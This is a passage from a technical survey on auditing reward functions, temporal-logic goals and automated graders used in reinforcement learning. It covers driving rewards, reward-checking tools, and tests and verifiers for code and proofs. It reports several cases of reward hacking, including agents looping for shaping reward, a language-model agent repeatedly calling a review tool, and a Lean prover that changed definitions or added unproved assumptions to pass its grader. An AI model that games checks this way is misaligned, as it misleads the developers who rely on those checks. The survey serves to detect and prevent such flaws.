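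samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 1 in 1,000 and 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps, and show that formulas that can be are learnable. They also tested several learning algorithms for LTL, and all of them needed far more samples as the rare events became rarer.

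An auditor faces this problem only when estimating the probabilities from data, because a correct model supplies them. Suppose the robot has crossed the shortcut 1,000 times without falling. The risk of falling on each crossing could be zero, so that using the shortcut forever satisfies the formula with probability 1, or it could be 0.2 per cent, which makes that probability 0. Alur and colleagues prove that safety goals are generally this sensitive, while discounted rewards are not.

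It is therefore safer to include any transition that might be possible, even if it never appeared in the data. The accepting components depend only on which transitions are possible, so a rough guess at a small probability is enough to find them. The auditor still needs reasonable probability estimates to compute the chance of reaching them.

### Ways round the limits

A designer can give the task a deadline, such as "visit A and B at least once an hour during an eight-hour shift." Whether the robot succeeded can then be determined when the shift ends, so the negative results don't apply. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with formulas over finite runs like this one. An undiscounted reward of 1 at the end of each successful run has an expected value equal to the probability of success.

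The learner can also use extra knowledge about the environment. For example, there are methods with PAC guarantees for a learner that knows the smallest transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that guesses this number. At stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it sets the allowed error and chance of failure to the same value. In the patrol building, the rarest event has probability 0.05 and the gap between ramp and lift is 0.057. From stage 5 onwards, 1/2ᵏ is at most 1/32, which is below both numbers, so each stage returns the best policy with a probability of at least 31/32, or about 97 per cent.

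Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the method makes only finitely many mistakes. The learner can't determine when it has made the last one, because that depends on the numbers it is estimating. The method works directly with the probability of reaching a target and uses no rewards, so an auditor would have only the formula and its automaton to check.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) translates a class of formulas into average rewards for agents that learn in one continuous run. The class contains only formulas that no finite beginning of a run can violate. It includes "visit A and B again and again" but not "never enter C", because a single step into C violates that formula permanently. The method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, or close to it.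 This assumption fails if the robot can fall down a stairwell and never get out.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample sizes for tasks that require repeated visits under a constraint. Its learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot. The paper leaves the more general class of formulas for future work.

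### Checking the formula itself

None of these guarantees helps if the formula is wrong. The simplest check is for satisfiability, which means that at least one run could make the formula true. "Always stay in A, and visit B again and again" is unsatisfiable if A and B are separate rooms. To test for satisfiability, the auditor searches the automaton for a reachable cycle that includes an accepting transition. If there is none, every policy has the value 0, which makes the objective trivial in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The auditor should also check the formula's negation. If that is unsatisfiable, every run satisfies the original formula, so the formula doesn't constrain the agent.

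A formula can pass this check and still be impossible to satisfy in a particular environment. The patrol formula is still satisfiable with "never enter the hall" added, since the robot could move directly between A and B in some other environment. In this building, the only way out of the dock leads through the hall, so the highest probability of satisfying the formula is 0.

A formula is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever its surroundings do, which is a stronger requirement than satisfiability. The formula "give a grant exactly one step before each request" is satisfiable because some runs satisfy it, but an agent that can't predict requests can't guarantee it. A realizability check treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the requests and the agent chooses the grants. In the worst case, this takes far longer than a satisfiability check. With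 an MDP, the auditor has probabilities for the requests and can instead compute the agent's best chance of satisfying the formula.

### Requests that never come

Now consider a formula that passes all these checks, "every request is eventually granted":

G (*request* → F *grant*).

A robot that must answer every request from a call button can satisfy this goal by serving every caller or by unplugging the button, since there are then no requests to answer. Meeting the goal by unplugging the button is called vacuous satisfaction. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted in the same way.

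The bad solution can even be more likely to satisfy the formula than the intended one. If each job carries a 1 per cent risk that the robot breaks down for good before finishing, the robot has about a 61 per cent chance of serving 50 callers in a row. If the calls never stop, it is certain to fail eventually. Unplugging the button is certain to satisfy the formula, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying it will unplug the button.

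Bacchiani tests for this by replacing part of the formula with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing *grant* with "false" gives G ¬*request*, which is true only if no request ever occurs. If a successful run also satisfies this stricter formula, the grants played no part in its success. Replacing *request* with "true" gives G F *grant*, which detects an agent that keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone has asked.

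Bacchiani applies the test mainly to trained policies, but an auditor with a model can use it before training. If the stricter formula has the same maximum probability as the original, at least one optimal policy is vacuous. Bacchiani also computes how often success must be vacuous among policies that reach a given probability of success. If it must always be vacuous, the environment is the cause, and more training won't help.

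One experiment used FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani added a square called *act* and the rule that a visit to *act* must eventually lead to a *reset*. Two equally short routes reach the goal, one through *act* and then *reset*, and one that avoids both. An agent loses nothing by taking the first route, but agents trained on a reward for satisfying the formula tended to avoid *act*. Of 50 such agents, 44 satisfied the rule vacuously, by never visiting *act*, more often than comparable agents did. Agents with an added shaping reward tended to do the opposite. In Taxi, another standard test, all the agents avoided the situation that would have required them to visit a maintenance point.

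These agents were optimal for their objective, so a designer who wants the other behaviour has to change the formula. For the call button, adding "never unplug the button" rules out one trick but not others, such as blocking the door. Adding "requests occur again and again" makes the robot responsible for the number of requests, so it may press the button itself if it can. It is better to remove the robot's ability to prevent or create requests. If that isn't possible, the auditor can list the actions that change how often requests occur and ask the designer which are acceptable.

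Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes can be uninformative. If a policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both and any difference between the trained agents may be chance. Bacchiani then screened 173 published task specifications containing 4,526 places where an auditor could weaken the specification. Only 631 of these passed a basic check that the change would produce a meaningful comparison.

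### How large a model the tools can check

The size of the formula seldom limits model checking. The automaton for a patrol of ten rooms needs only eleven states, one for each room the robot might have to visit next and one for failure. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that existing tools build the automata for typical goals in milliseconds, although deeply nested formulas can produce enormous ones.

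The environment is usually the larger factor. PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, can both check LTL formulas. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) uses 96 benchmark problems to compare several ways of storing a model. The most direct is a list of all transitions. At 16 bytes per transition and ten transitions per state, 100 million states need 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has. The 6.4 billion states of the boat race would need about a terabyte. Decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once, can hold much larger models if the models are regular enough.

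Published experiments that combine LTL with learning are much smaller. Hahn and colleagues used 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. At that size, a model checker can compute the exact answer, and they used one to confirm the probabilities their agents had learned.

An auditor also has to check numerical precision. Some methods stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next, which doesn't guarantee that they are close to the answer. Palasamudram and colleagues use bounded value iteration, which computes a lower and an upper limit and stops when the two nearly meet. End components can keep the limits apart. In the patrol building, the upper limit for the stuck lift starts at 1 and stays there, because its only transition leads back to itself. The upper limit for taking the lift from the dock is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so the limits at the dock never get closer than 0.857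 and 1. The remedy is to shrink each end component to a single state, as in the boat race, and set its value to 0 if no action leads out of it and it isn't accepting. Both limits at the dock then converge to 0.857.

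## Self-driving rewards and a rule-based checker: comparing outcomes by arithmetic

Model checking needs a model of the environment, and nobody can list every state of a city street. An auditor who has only the reward function can still write down a few ways a drive might end, calculate the return of each by hand and check whether better outcomes have higher returns. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely, usually by writing to the researchers for details.

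"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee about the best policy | 13 of 19 used shaping; the 8 of these examined closely gave no guarantee |
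| Preference order | A worse outcome with a higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the reward | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
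| Trial-and-error design | Retuning the reward after watching agents train | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions | 9 of 10 failed |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because collisions are impossible in the tenth paper's task.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

The second check compares a car that stays parked with a drive that goes well until a crash halfway through. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car.

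One of the rewards, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress along the shortest route and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car in a collision, equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, moves into the other lane and crashes halfway earns about 501 points (500 + 3 − 2), while a car that stays parked earns 0.

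The returns for all nine rewards follow. Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and they left the returns undiscounted, as is usual for tasks that end.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Town driving, with imitation learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
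| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, with a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed. The reward formula gives −2,342, and the paper's later figures for this task match that value.)

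In the first seven tasks, the reward for half a trip is far larger than the crash penalty. Longer routes make this worse, because the reward for driving grows with distance while the crash penalty stays the same. Discounting doesn't help. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, crashing halfway in CARLA yields about 158 points, and arriving yields about 166. The difference is small because the crash comes 300 steps into the drive, and by then discounting has shrunk the lost half of the trip to about 5 per cent of the total.

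Comparing outcomes can also reveal that a reward gives equal scores to outcomes that people don't value equally. Suppose a reward measures the share of the route that the car covers. A taxi service that drops every passenger off halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### How often the car may crash

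The junction and crowd rewards put the three outcomes in the right order. But a driver doesn't choose between a certain crash and a certain arrival, so the third check looks at gambles. It finds the probability p of arriving at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Rearranging this gives the number of successful drives per crash at the break-even point:

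p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)].

For the junction, the break-even ratio of safe crossings to crashes is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5, so a car that makes six safe crossings for every crash outscores one that stays parked. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, which puts the break-even rate at about one crash every 110 metres.

The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, with a break-even rate of one crash per kilometre. Using a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, Knox and colleagues found that a car crashing 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still score higher by driving than by not driving. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 for its break-even rate to match those drivers' crash rate.

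A new agent crashes often, so a penalty that large could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They add that a small fixed penalty would stop being adequate as the agent improves, because a better driver risks less by taking chances.

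*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has a simpler example, with returns of 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash. These returns rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten and succeeds on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it outscores an idling one.

### Loops that trial and error hides

For the fourth check, the auditor takes a run in which a trained agent behaved badly, changes it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them, though subtler flaws can survive. In the racing game, the reward favoured the middle of the track, so the agent stayed there even where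 another line would have been faster.

Retuning also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of test conditions and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. An agent could therefore discover a loop in the final run that it did not have time to find in the earlier, shorter ones.

An auditor can make the same comparison before training by imagining the loop. For example, the town-driving reward used with imitation learning gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, and arriving ends the drive without a bonus. Covering 1 km at 60 km/h takes a minute and scores 36,000 points. The time limit is six minutes, so a car that circled the block at that speed until then could score 216,000, less any penalties for cornering too fast or steering against its route instructions.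 Knox and colleagues do not make this comparison or report that the trained car circled.

The discount factor in that task was 0.9, which makes rewards more than a few seconds away almost worthless. At the start of the drive, circling and arriving are therefore both worth about 600 points. But a car about to arrive would lose nearly all of those points by finishing, so the flaw matters most near the destination.

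This method only tests loops that somebody has thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general framework for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks, and considers it impractical to look for every unintended incentive by hand. It suggests that programs that generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends asking what the model could get away with if each reward term were missing. In its example, a search agent drifts into searching too much because extra searches occasionally help and usually have little downside, so the designer adds a penalty for wasted ones.

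With a model of the vehicle, an auditor can find bad drives automatically instead of having to imagine them. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) writes the reward as an automaton and checks it together with a vehicle model in the model checker UPPAAL. If a required property fails, such as the rule that reward must not increase once the car is in an unsafe situation, UPPAAL returns a counterexample that the designer can study before training.

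### A checker with 44 rules

The free program *goodhart* (Sheridan, 2026) automates much of this arithmetic. The user lists the sources of reward and gives each one's value, whether the agent receives it on every step or at the end, whether the agent has to act to get it, and whether the designer intends the agent to collect it. The user also enters the length of a run and the discount factor. The program then applies 44 rules. Nineteen check the reward, 17 check the training settings and the neural network's design, and eight print hints about flaws that the program can't detect. It returns an error code when it finds a critical flaw, so a team can use it to block a training run automatically.

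The field for the designer's intention supplies what the reward function lacks, such as whether the corridor robot should patrol or leave.

One rule covers respawning rewards, which an agent can collect repeatedly. If a lap takes k steps and gives c points, a run of N steps can earn about cN/k points, and the program compares this with the reward for the goal. In its built-in version of CoastRunners, the loop has an expected value of 800 and the goal a value of 100, so the program reports a critical flaw. Both numbers depend on how Sheridan encoded the game, but the loop would still be worth more than the goal if the encoding overstated the loop's value sevenfold.

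The idling rule covers rewards that an agent can get by doing nothing. The program's documentation includes a reward that gives 1 point per step for staying alive and half a point per unit of speed, with γ = 0.99. Standing still is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and moving at speed 1 is worth about 150 if the agent never falls. Standing still is worth more if the risk of a fatal fall while moving exceeds about 0.5 per cent per step.

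*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a similar loop in a language-model agent that makes presentations. The agent's reward included a bonus of 0.01 for every successful step. After 1,000 training steps, the agent spent all 35 of its turns calling a tool that reviews the slides, earning 0.35 points without making any slides. The average reward had been negative earlier in training, so the loop earned a higher reward than before. The paper recommends penalizing calls to tools that only report information, or reducing the reward each time the agent uses them. It also attributes the loop to the lack of a penalty for drifting away from the original model during training.

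For early death, the documentation gives a goal worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a limit of 500 steps. The program reports that "death beats survival by 9.6x". Before discounting, an agent that survives all 500 steps without reaching the goal loses 5 points, while one that dies after 50 steps loses only 0.5. This is a serious problem for an agent that can't find the goal. But reaching the goal in fewer than 150 steps is better than dying at step 50, so the best policy may be the intended one. It is also impossible to tell from these three numbers whether the agent can die, though a fuller description can include the probability of death.

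A related rule checks for deaths that let an agent replay a high-reward level, as in the video game Road Runner. Because this loop includes a death, an auditor who treats death as a terminal state will miss it.

The shaping rules distinguish potential-based rewards from bonuses that an agent can collect by going round a cycle. The program can't run the graph test without a list of transitions, so it then has to rely on the user's description of the bonus.

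### What the proofs cover

Sheridan links 24 of the rules to theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The links have three strengths:

- For 13 rules, the program's check is a direct instance of the theorem.
- For seven, the theorem proves the core of the rule, and the program adds discounting and thresholds.
- For four, the theorem explains why the problem matters, but the program looks for a pattern that only suggests it.

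The other 20 rules have no linked proof. The theorems include the results on potential-based shaping and hackability, such as the need for at least three policies.

A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from certain numbers. For example, if a loop is worth 800 points and the goal is worth 100, an agent that maximises return will choose the loop when it can't have both. Lean can't check whether those numbers describe the real game, or whether the user forgot a source of reward or entered the designer's intention in the wrong field. A user who lists a respawning target as a one-off reward will get a wrong answer even though the rule is correct. The proofs cover the mathematics but not the Python code that applies it, so a programming error could still produce a wrong verdict.

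### 213 encoded rewards

Sheridan's *Reward Failure Dataset* contains 213 rewards from 134 papers published between 1983 and 2025, of which 135 are documented failures and 78 are sound designs. The rewards come from 18 fields, including robotics, driving, finance and healthcare. Of the 213, 66 are the program's built-in examples, and 27 come from a well-known catalogue of agents that exploited their objectives. GPT-4 wrote another 27 for Eureka, a system that generates and tests reward code, and the remaining 93 come from other papers.

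Each entry records whether the reward worked, how it failed, which rules fired and why Sheridan chose each setting. It also records the basis for the encoding, which can be the original paper, code, a tutorial or "unverified folklore".

The dataset's description gives no accuracy figure, but a reader could use the dataset's fields to calculate the share of failures that the program flags and the share of sound designs that it flags by mistake. These two figures would be more informative than overall accuracy, because a program that flagged every reward would be right 63 per cent of the time.

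Even good scores would be hard to interpret, because Sheridan both wrote the rules and encoded the cases, usually from papers that already described the failure. Someone who knows that a boat went in circles is likely to describe its targets as respawning, but a designer who hasn't trained an agent yet may not think to include that. A stronger test would have people who don't know what happened encode the rewards from the original task descriptions, then run the program on their encodings. Sheridan's written reasons for each setting would make it easier to see where the two encodings differ.

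### Flaws outside the list

Sheridan lists flaws that the program can't detect. Some depend on details of the environment, such as errors in a physics simulator that let a character travel by standing on a box it is moving. Others arise during learning. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, so no check of the reward could have found the problem. The program can't detect a missing term either, as when the reward for a fusion reactor controller ignored the balance between magnetic coils. It also doesn't cover games in which the opponents learn too, or scores that depend on a whole run, such as an investment's return relative to its risk.

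The list also includes learned reward models, which developers train on human judgements and then use to score a language model's answers. Such a model is a neural network with no list of reward sources, so the user has nothing to enter and the program can only print a warning.

The checks that compare whole outcomes carry over more easily to learned rewards, because the auditor only needs a score for each outcome. A learned driving reward can score a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival just as a formula can. Knox and colleagues suggest using their checks this way, though they expect them to give only a partial evaluation. With a formula, the auditor can also see why the crash scored well and predict what would happen on a longer route, whereas a comparison made with a network establishes little beyond the examples in it.

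### Rewards written by language models

Language models make reward functions quick to produce, so there are more of them to check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* studied rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds and simulated robots. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. Fifty forward steps give 1 point, which equals the task's own maximum reward. An auditor who listed "keep walking" as a possible outcome would have found the flaw by multiplying the reward per step by the number of steps.

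The paper calls this failure reward flooding. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment's interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. Bonuses too small to guide the agent were rarer.

The paper's own method detects such failures after a trial run of 500 episodes, so it isn't a static audit. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, the program reports possible reward hacking and the language model revises its code. On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping, 58.3 per cent with the model's first attempt and 97.6 per cent after revision.

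Much of this improvement may have come from general advice that can be written without a trial run. When the researchers kept a general list of common failures in the prompt but removed the specific diagnoses, agents still reached 87.6 per cent, which was not significantly different from the full method. With neither the list nor the diagnoses, they reached 68.6 per cent. In a later comparison, the researchers used the same advice for the first attempt as for the revisions and tested three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between first attempts and revised rewards was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

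The test for reward hacking also raised false alarms. On a harder task, removing the test increased the average success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, although each figure comes from only three runs. An agent that is still learning can collect a lot of shaping reward before it first completes the task, and the test cannot distinguish this from an agent stuck in a loop.

Interface errors are easier to catch in advance. When the prompt fully described the actions and the available data, every generated function passed an automatic check for invalid action numbers and undocumented fields. That check can't catch a function that rewards dropping the key when the model meant to reward picking it up, because both action numbers are valid.

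## Unit tests and proof checkers as rewards: measuring what they wrongly accept

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write programs and proofs. A grading program runs the code on a set of tests, or checks every step of the proof. The model usually gets a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the episode, so it can't collect more by repeating actions within the episode. The check should instead look for wrong answers that the grader accepts. A fixed grader accepts the same wrong answer every time, so the model can collect the reward again whenever the task comes up in training.

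GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. Suppose the checker accepts three of a model's eight answers, and one of the three is wrong. All three score about 1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right ones. If the wrong answer is the only one accepted, it scores 2.65.

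### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much such errors matter. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and its extension, MBPP+, has about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one version and the MBPP+ tests in the other. Both versions used the same tasks, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points for the harm that the original tests might do to performance on new tasks.

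Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the model. A task's leakiness is the share of answers passing the original tests that fail the MBPP+ tests. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts. If 4 of 16 answers pass and 2 of those are wrong, the leakiness is 50 per cent, but the false-positive rate is 2 of the 14 wrong answers, or 14 per cent. Leakiness is more useful here because it estimates how much of the reward goes to wrong answers.

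The audit predicted this well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between a task's leakiness and its share of wrongly rewarded answers during training (1 would mean identical rankings). Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| Model | Rank correlation | Rewarded answers failing MBPP+, leaky minus clean tasks | Share of these failures that were really wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
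| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

The leaky original tests inflated the Qwen model's training reward by 8.37 points, but replacing them with MBPP+ tests hardly improved the model's skill. On tasks not used in training, the version trained with MBPP+ tests passed 0.20 percentage points more often than the version trained with the original tests (90 per cent interval −0.42 to 0.74). Training improved both versions by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks.

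This is partly because the MBPP+ tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 wrongly rewarded answers from the Qwen runs and confirmed only 48 per cent as wrong code. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests. In one task, the program must find the longest run of capital letters, but the reference solution has a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests require wrong answers.

The model also didn't learn to exploit the leaks. About 15 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong both early and late in training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single exploit. The share of wrong answers didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models either, although the Llama experiment would probably not have detected a rise of four points.

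An audit like this therefore shows where wrong answers will be rewarded, but not how much harm that will do. It helps a developer decide what to repair, since fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded answers. It also gives the developer a reason not to treat a rising training reward as a measure of skill. The result doesn't establish that tests that accept wrong answers are harmless for larger models, longer tasks or much longer training.

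The audit can also miss leaks in tasks that the model rarely solves. If only four sampled answers pass and all four are right, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60 per cent. Answers collected during training revealed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean.

### Errors that work on many tasks

Random grading errors tend to average out, because the grader rewards a given wrong answer on some attempts and not on others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies systematic errors, in which the grader always misjudges answers with a certain property. In its controlled experiments, such errors could delay learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, depending on the type of error. This may differ from Zhang's result because answers to many tasks can share a property. A model that learns to produce it can collect reward across those tasks, whereas a wrong program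 for one MBPP task is little use on another.

Some of these errors are easy to find by testing the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives examples such as a maths grader that accepts the first number in a response, and a code grader that treats printed text as evidence that a program works. Its method runs a faulty grader and a stricter one on the same generated answers and records where they disagree. Simple searches reliably found wrong answers that earned a high reward. The method requires no training, but it does need a stricter grader for comparison.

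An auditor can also have a language model search for wrong answers that the tests accept. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8 per cent. Not every difference is a mistake. When only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted, the figures are 8.2 and 21.8 per cent. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the attacking model.

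Repairing the tests can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of the new tests failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch catches these errors before training.

### A correct verifier with the wrong specification

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every input, but it establishes only what the specification requires. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports this problem with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, "requires" clauses state which inputs are allowed and "ensures" clauses state what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the "ensures" clauses for every allowed input.

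Tan gave a 7-billion-parameter model programming tasks with complete clauses but an empty program body. A program that passed verification earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. A separate check gave no reward to answers that changed the clauses or turned verification off. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then examined logged answers to five of these tasks and found that some specifications were too weak and others revealed the solution.

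In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only requirement on the result was

ensures result >= 0.

The model's whole program was "result := 0". The specification required a result of at least zero, so the verifier correctly accepted the program even though it ignores its inputs. The program satisfied the specification vacuously, as in the example of the unplugged call button.

In a task about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function that computed a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value. The model wrote a program that called this function. The program is correct (a 5 by 4 farm gives 20 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 12), but the model got full reward without having to work out the formula, which was the skill Tan wanted to train.

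An auditor could catch both flaws without training a model. The auditor can find weak specifications by submitting trivial programs that return 0, "false" or an empty list, and seeing which ones the verifier accepts. Specifications that reveal too much can be found by searching for clauses that set the result equal to a function the program can call. Dafny lets a designer mark a function as "ghost", so that specifications can use it but the compiled program can't. Marking the function as ghost wouldn't be enough for the farm task, because the model could still copy the formula.

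*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a more general way to show that a specification is weak. The method produces two programs that both pass verification but give different results on the same input. For Cowbell Packing, "return 0" and "return 1" would be such a pair. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters, because some tasks have several right answers. Weak specifications also occur outside training data. *DafnyCert* cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

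Tan's own remedy was to have Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of 677 from the source used in the first run. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The drop from the earlier 0.581 doesn't measure how much of that reward came from bad specifications, because Tan also added tasks from other sources and changed the answer format.

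### Measuring how much a specification rules out

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A specification is sound for a program if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. Dafny's verifier checks only soundness, so it accepts the empty specification "ensures true" for every program, since that specification allows any result.

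To estimate completeness, Huang and colleagues run the program on various inputs, replace each output with a wrong one, and count how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification below requires only that the result for a non-empty list be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires that result to be in the list.

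| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The scores are 1/4 and 3/4. Adding a clause that requires −1 for an empty list raises the score to 4/4.

The training reward gives 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong results it rejects. The weak specification earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. Without another rule, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 earned by a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to empty specifications, including "requires false", which allows no inputs and so leaves nothing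 to prove.

A nearly empty specification could still pass the filter. For example, "The result is at least −1" is true of this program but rejects none of the four wrong results. It would earn 0.50 unless the filter also classified it as trivial, but a specification that rejects some of the wrong results would earn more.

Even specifications in existing datasets can score badly. In one dataset, a program searches a list for an item and reports whether the item is there. The specification requires the item to be in the list if the program reports finding it, but requires nothing if the program reports that it is missing, so a program that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. This specification rejects 2 of 8 wrong results, while one that covers both answers rejects all 8.

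Both parts of the reward matter. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for passing verification, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected 29 per cent of the wrong results instead of 22 per cent, but its specifications passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. It had learned to reject wrong results by writing specifications that Dafny couldn't prove for the real program.

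The same tests could screen fixed specifications like Tan's before training. For Cowbell Packing, they would show that the specification accepts any wrong answer that isn't negative. Building 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250. However, the auditor needs a correct program for each task, because the method treats the program's output as correct. Passing a finite set of tests also doesn't prove that a specification is complete.

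### Invalid proofs and a sudden rise in pass rate

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Meituan trained to write proofs in Lean. The grader compiled each file and checked that the theorem's statement had not changed, but it let the model edit the rest of the file. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply because the model had found ways to make the file compile without proving the original theorem, such as changing a definition that the theorem relied on or adding an unproved assumption.

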